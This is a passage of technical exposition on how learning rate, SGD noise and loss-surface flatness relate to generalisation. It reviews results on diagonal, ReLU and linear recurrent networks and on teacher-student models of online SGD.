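Under full-batch gradient descent, displacements along different directions of curvature do not affect one another. For stability, each curvature has to be at most 2/η, but their sum can be much larger. Under SGD, a displacement in one direction causes a prediction error, and the correction moves the parameters along g, which disturbs the other directions too. With 100 directions of curvature 1, gradient descent is stable up to η = 2, but SGD is stable only up to η = 0.02 at most.

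The trace bound is an upper bound on the noise limit and can be far above it. In the earlier case of 99 flat examples and one steep one, the trace is 1, so the bound allows learning rates up to 2, but the noise limit is 0.02. The bound is close to the noise limit only when |g| is similar for all examples.

The diffusion approximation has nearly the same limit as SGD when many directions share the curvature. Its limit depends on E|g|⁴ − tr(H²) instead of E|g|⁴, because the diffusion lacks the squared mean step. With 100 equal curvatures and the same |g| for all examples, the limit rises only from 0.02 for SGD to 0.0202 for the diffusion. With a single direction, the subtraction can remove the limit. Any benefit from a small trace therefore comes mostly from batch noise, which the diffusion includes, rather than from overshooting.

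### From the trace to the test error

For a diagonal network with coefficients βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ and inputs whose mean square is 1,

tr(H) ≈ Σᵢ (uᵢ² + vᵢ²) ≥ 2 Σᵢ |uᵢvᵢ| = 2‖β‖₁.

Any exact fit that is stable for SGD therefore has an ℓ1 norm of at most about 1/η. For noiseless labels from a linear teacher β⋆, Wu and Su prove that the test error of such a fit is at most of order (‖β⋆‖₁ + 1/η)²/n, apart from logarithmic factors, and the number of inputs enters only through a logarithm. Unlike the earlier results on diagonal networks, this bound does not depend on where training starts. However, the learning rate cannot be raised indefinitely, because eventually no exact fit is stable. If the smallest ℓ1 norm of any exact fit is 3, for example, this happens once η exceeds about 1/3.

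Wu and Su conclude that stability constrains full-batch gradient descent too weakly to guarantee that it generalises well. When the inputs have mean zero, the sharpness is roughly the largest value of uᵢ² + vᵢ², so stability limits each coefficient to about 1/η but lets their sum grow with the number of inputs. However, their proof of this sharpness estimate needs more examples than inputs, and then only one set of coefficients normally fits the data, so all minima make the same predictions. A weak guarantee also does not prove that gradient descent generalises badly.

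The experiment covers the case where the choice of minimum matters. It used 1,000 inputs, three of them relevant, and 300 examples. Wu and Su started training from large weights, so that a small starting scale could not explain any preference for small norms, and capped the gradient's length to prevent early divergence. As the learning rate rose, the trace at SGD's solution stayed close to 2/η and the test error fell substantially, while the sharpness and test error of gradient descent's solution barely changed.

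The second kind of network has one layer of ReLU neurons and predicts Σⱼ aⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x). For d-dimensional inputs spread evenly over a sphere of radius √d,

tr(H) ≈ ½ Σⱼ (|wⱼ|² + d aⱼ²) ≥ √d Σⱼ |aⱼ||wⱼ|.

The last sum is the path norm. Standard results bound the test error of a network that fits the training data exactly by roughly d/n times the square of this norm. The test error at a stable minimum of SGD is therefore at most of order 1/(η²n), regardless of the number of neurons.

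For gradient descent, the corresponding bound is larger by a factor of d. It is still useful because ReLU outputs are never negative, so the average of g over the examples is not zero. The sharpness is at least the squared length of this average, which grows with the weights of all neurons. Similarly, in diagonal networks, stability limits the ℓ1 norm under gradient descent as well if every input has a non-zero mean. SGD's advantage in this theory therefore depends on the data.

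Gradient descent is also stable at larger learning rates than SGD. Wu and Su consider the comparison fairer when gradient descent has √d times SGD's learning rate, which makes the two bounds equal. They tested this with 100 inputs, 100 neurons and 300 examples. Both methods improved as the learning rate rose, but SGD still had the lower test error. At the largest rates, SGD did better even though its path norm was larger, so stability cannot be the whole explanation. The theorem also requires on the order of d² examples, far more than the 300 used.

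### Rescaling the weights

In 2017, Dinh and colleagues raised a well-known objection to explanations based on flatness. They pointed out that sharpness depends on how a network represents a function. A network that predicts uvx, with weights u and v, makes the same predictions at (1, 1) as at (10, 0.1). On the loss ½(uv − 1)², the sharpness is 2 at the first point and about 100 at the second. The weights of ReLU neurons can be rescaled in the same way, so every good solution has arbitrarily sharp copies that generalise equally well.

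This shows that a minimum can generalise well without being flat, but not that flat minima can generalise badly. Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, point out that rescaling cannot make a solution arbitrarily flat, because the sharpness is lowest when the weights are balanced. Wu and Su's argument requires only that flat minima generalise well. A small trace forces the ℓ1 norm or the path norm to be small, and rescaling does not change either norm.

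Another reply is to measure sharpness in a way that rescaling does not affect. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima* (Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta, 2026) uses tr(G⁻¹H), where G is the Fisher information matrix. This matrix describes how strongly the model's predicted probabilities respond to small parameter changes. Rescaling the weights changes G and H in the same way, so the effects cancel.

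With squared loss, the cancellation can also hide the difference between a good exact fit and a bad one. If the model treats label noise as Gaussian with variance 1, G equals H at every exact fit. The measure, using a pseudo-inverse where G has no inverse, is then just the number of directions that affect the predictions. Two exact fits with the same number of these directions get the same value, even if one generalises better. In the two-weight example, the measure is 1 at every minimum.

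Ahmed and colleagues tested the measure with cross-entropy loss, for which G and H can differ at the end of training. They trained a three-layer network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, for 20 epochs and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 30. With batches of 128 and one run per setting, the results were:

| Learning rate | MNIST: sharpness measure | MNIST: test accuracy | CIFAR-10: sharpness measure | CIFAR-10: test accuracy |
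|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 73,102 | 96.8% | 1,176,416 | 71.7% |
| 0.01 | 7,629 | 98.1% | 386,314 | 80.7% |
| 0.05 | 168 | 98.5% | 148,639 | 74.8% |
| 0.1 | 3,668 | 97.7% | 95,287 | 60.9% |

On MNIST, the same run had the best measure and the best accuracy, and both got worse at the highest learning rate. On CIFAR-10, the measure kept falling while accuracy dropped by 20 percentage points from its peak. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the drop to unstable training that never reached a proper minimum. All runs trained for the same number of epochs, so those at a learning rate of 0.001 may also have been undertrained, which would make small learning rates look worse than they are.

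The experiments also do not show that the new measure predicts accuracy better than the ordinary trace does. Computing all of G is impractical, so Ahmed and colleagues used only its diagonal and added a small constant to each entry. The resulting estimate of the measure is not exactly invariant under rescaling. In their SGD runs with different batch sizes, it was always between about 430 and 500 times the ordinary trace, so the two measures carried almost the same information.

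### Flat networks that fit label noise

With logistic loss, the usual loss for two-class problems, a minimum can be flat and still generalise badly. If the network's output is f and the label y is 1 or −1, the loss is log(1 + e^(−yf)). Its curvature with respect to f is 0.25 at f = 0 but only 0.00005 at f = 10. The loss can therefore be flat just because the network is very confident, whether or not the labels are right.

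Qiao and Wang turned this into a theorem for two-layer ReLU networks with one input. Take n evenly spaced training points with any labels, including completely random ones. For every confidence level γ, there is a network that outputs γ or −γ at each point, always with the sign of the label, and has a sharpness of at most order

(n²γ + 1)e^(−γ).

With 10 points and γ = 20, this expression is about 0.000004, so stability would not rule out such a network at any practical learning rate. By contrast, earlier work showed that with squared loss and noisy labels, all networks of this kind that fit the data exactly are sharp.

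Gradient descent can find these solutions. Qiao and Wang trained a network with 20 neurons on 10 points with random labels, using a learning rate of 1. Over 100,000 steps, the network fitted the labels as the training loss and the sharpness both went towards zero, and the sharpness never settled near 2/η.

Flatness still helps where the network's predictions are uncertain. Low sharpness limits how much the learned function can bend between the leftmost and rightmost points with uncertain predictions. Qiao and Wang prove an error bound of order n^(−2/5) for this region, close to the best possible rate. They assume that the network fits the training labels there at least as well as the true function does, and that its overall error falls as n grows, however slowly.

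The main experiments used full-batch gradient descent to train 400 neurons on 80, 160 or 400 noisy labels. Small learning rates gave complicated functions that overfitted, and larger ones gave simpler functions. Test error was lowest at an intermediate rate. If the learning rate is too large, the functions that remain stable may be too simple to match the true one. More data reduced overfitting at small rates, so larger rates helped less.

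### Flat minima that fail on longer sequences

A large learning rate can also favour solutions that are worse on new data even when the training loss fits the task perfectly. Kamber and Parhi (2026), in *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization*, studied a linear recurrent network, which reads a sequence one observation at a time and predicts the next. It stores the past in a hidden state h:

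hₖ₊₁ = W₁hₖ + W₂yₖ, ŷₖ₊₁ = W₃hₖ₊₁.

Here yₖ is the current observation and ŷₖ₊₁ is the prediction of the next one. Starting from h = 0, the network predicts a weighted sum of past observations. The observation i steps before the current one has the weight matrix

Mᵢ = W₃W₁ⁱW₂.

Training on sequences with T predictions involves only M₀ to M_{T−1}. If the hidden state is large enough and the data are varied enough, every global minimum has the same values for these T matrices and makes the same predictions up to that length. The later matrices can differ greatly between minima. They depend on the powers of W₁ and therefore on ρ, the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of W₁ that affect the predictions. If ρ = 0.9, the influence of an observation 100 steps back shrinks by a factor of about 40,000. If ρ = 1.1, it grows by a factor of about 14,000, and errors on long sequences become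 very large.

Kamber and Parhi trained such networks by full-batch gradient descent with T = 4, 8 and 16 until the loss matched its minimum to machine precision. All runs for a given T used the same training data and initial weights. They then tested the networks on sequences of 10,000 steps and compared them with the Kalman predictor, the best possible predictor for the process that generated the data.

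The runs at learning rates of 0.016 and 0.017 never reached the edge of stability, and their errors stayed close to those of the Kalman predictor. Every run at the edge of stability failed on longer sequences, with an error that either levelled off above the best possible value or grew without limit. Among these runs, larger learning rates led to flatter minima, larger values of ρ and higher errors.

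To explain this, Kamber and Parhi suggest that the flattest minimum with a given ρ becomes flatter, or at least no sharper, as ρ grows. Raising the learning rate would then make all minima with small ρ unstable, leaving only those with longer-lasting or exploding memory. They have an exact formula for the sharpness of every minimum but have not proved this relation between sharpness and ρ. Sharpness alone cannot determine ρ, because multiplying W₂ by a constant and dividing W₃ by it changes the sharpness without changing the predictions.

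Batch noise does not contribute to this failure, and the result concerns one kind of generalisation in one simple model. Kamber and Parhi note that earlier work on transformers found the opposite, that larger learning rates improved performance on longer sequences.

### Errors that a lower final rate removes

A large learning rate can also raise the test error without changing the minimum. Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, trained two-layer students on fresh examples from a teacher with M hidden units. The students had L spare units, and the labels contained noise of variance σ². For sigmoidal units and a fixed second layer, half the mean squared error on noiseless labels settles at

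(ησ²/2π)(L + M/√3),

when η and σ are small. With a four-unit teacher, adding four spare units to a student of the same size raises the final error by a factor of 2.7.

Ideally, the spare units contribute nothing to the output, because there is nothing left for them to learn. But each noisy label pushes their weights away from this state, and at a constant learning rate SGD keeps fluctuating around it. The error is proportional to η, so it vanishes as η goes to zero. Without label noise, students that learn the teacher's units reach zero error. The formula therefore describes how widely SGD fluctuates around a good solution, not a tendency to converge to a bad one.

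Halving the learning rate η at the end of training would roughly halve this error, but would require more fresh examples. Setting η = 1/K for a student with K units is not enough to remove the effect of spare units, since the error of sigmoidal students still rose with K before levelling off. *Generalisation dynamics of online learning in over-parameterised neural networks* (2019), an earlier version of the paper by Goldt and colleagues, describes simulations with ReLU units in which the final error was again proportional to η. Increasing the batch size reduced this error, up to a batch size of about 100.

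The effect of spare units depends on which weights SGD trains. When Goldt and colleagues trained both layers of a sigmoidal student, several of its units learned the same teacher unit and the second layer averaged them. The error then fell as the student got larger. With a one-unit teacher and a small learning rate η, the error was proportional to η/K, where K is the number of student units, so a lower final learning rate still reduced it.

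With a limited dataset, lowering the learning rate cannot remove all of the error, because the student also fits the noise in the labels it sees repeatedly. The best student size then depends on the number of examples. For a four-unit teacher with 784 inputs, non-linear students generalised best with four units when they had about 39,000 examples, but larger students did better with only about 3,000.
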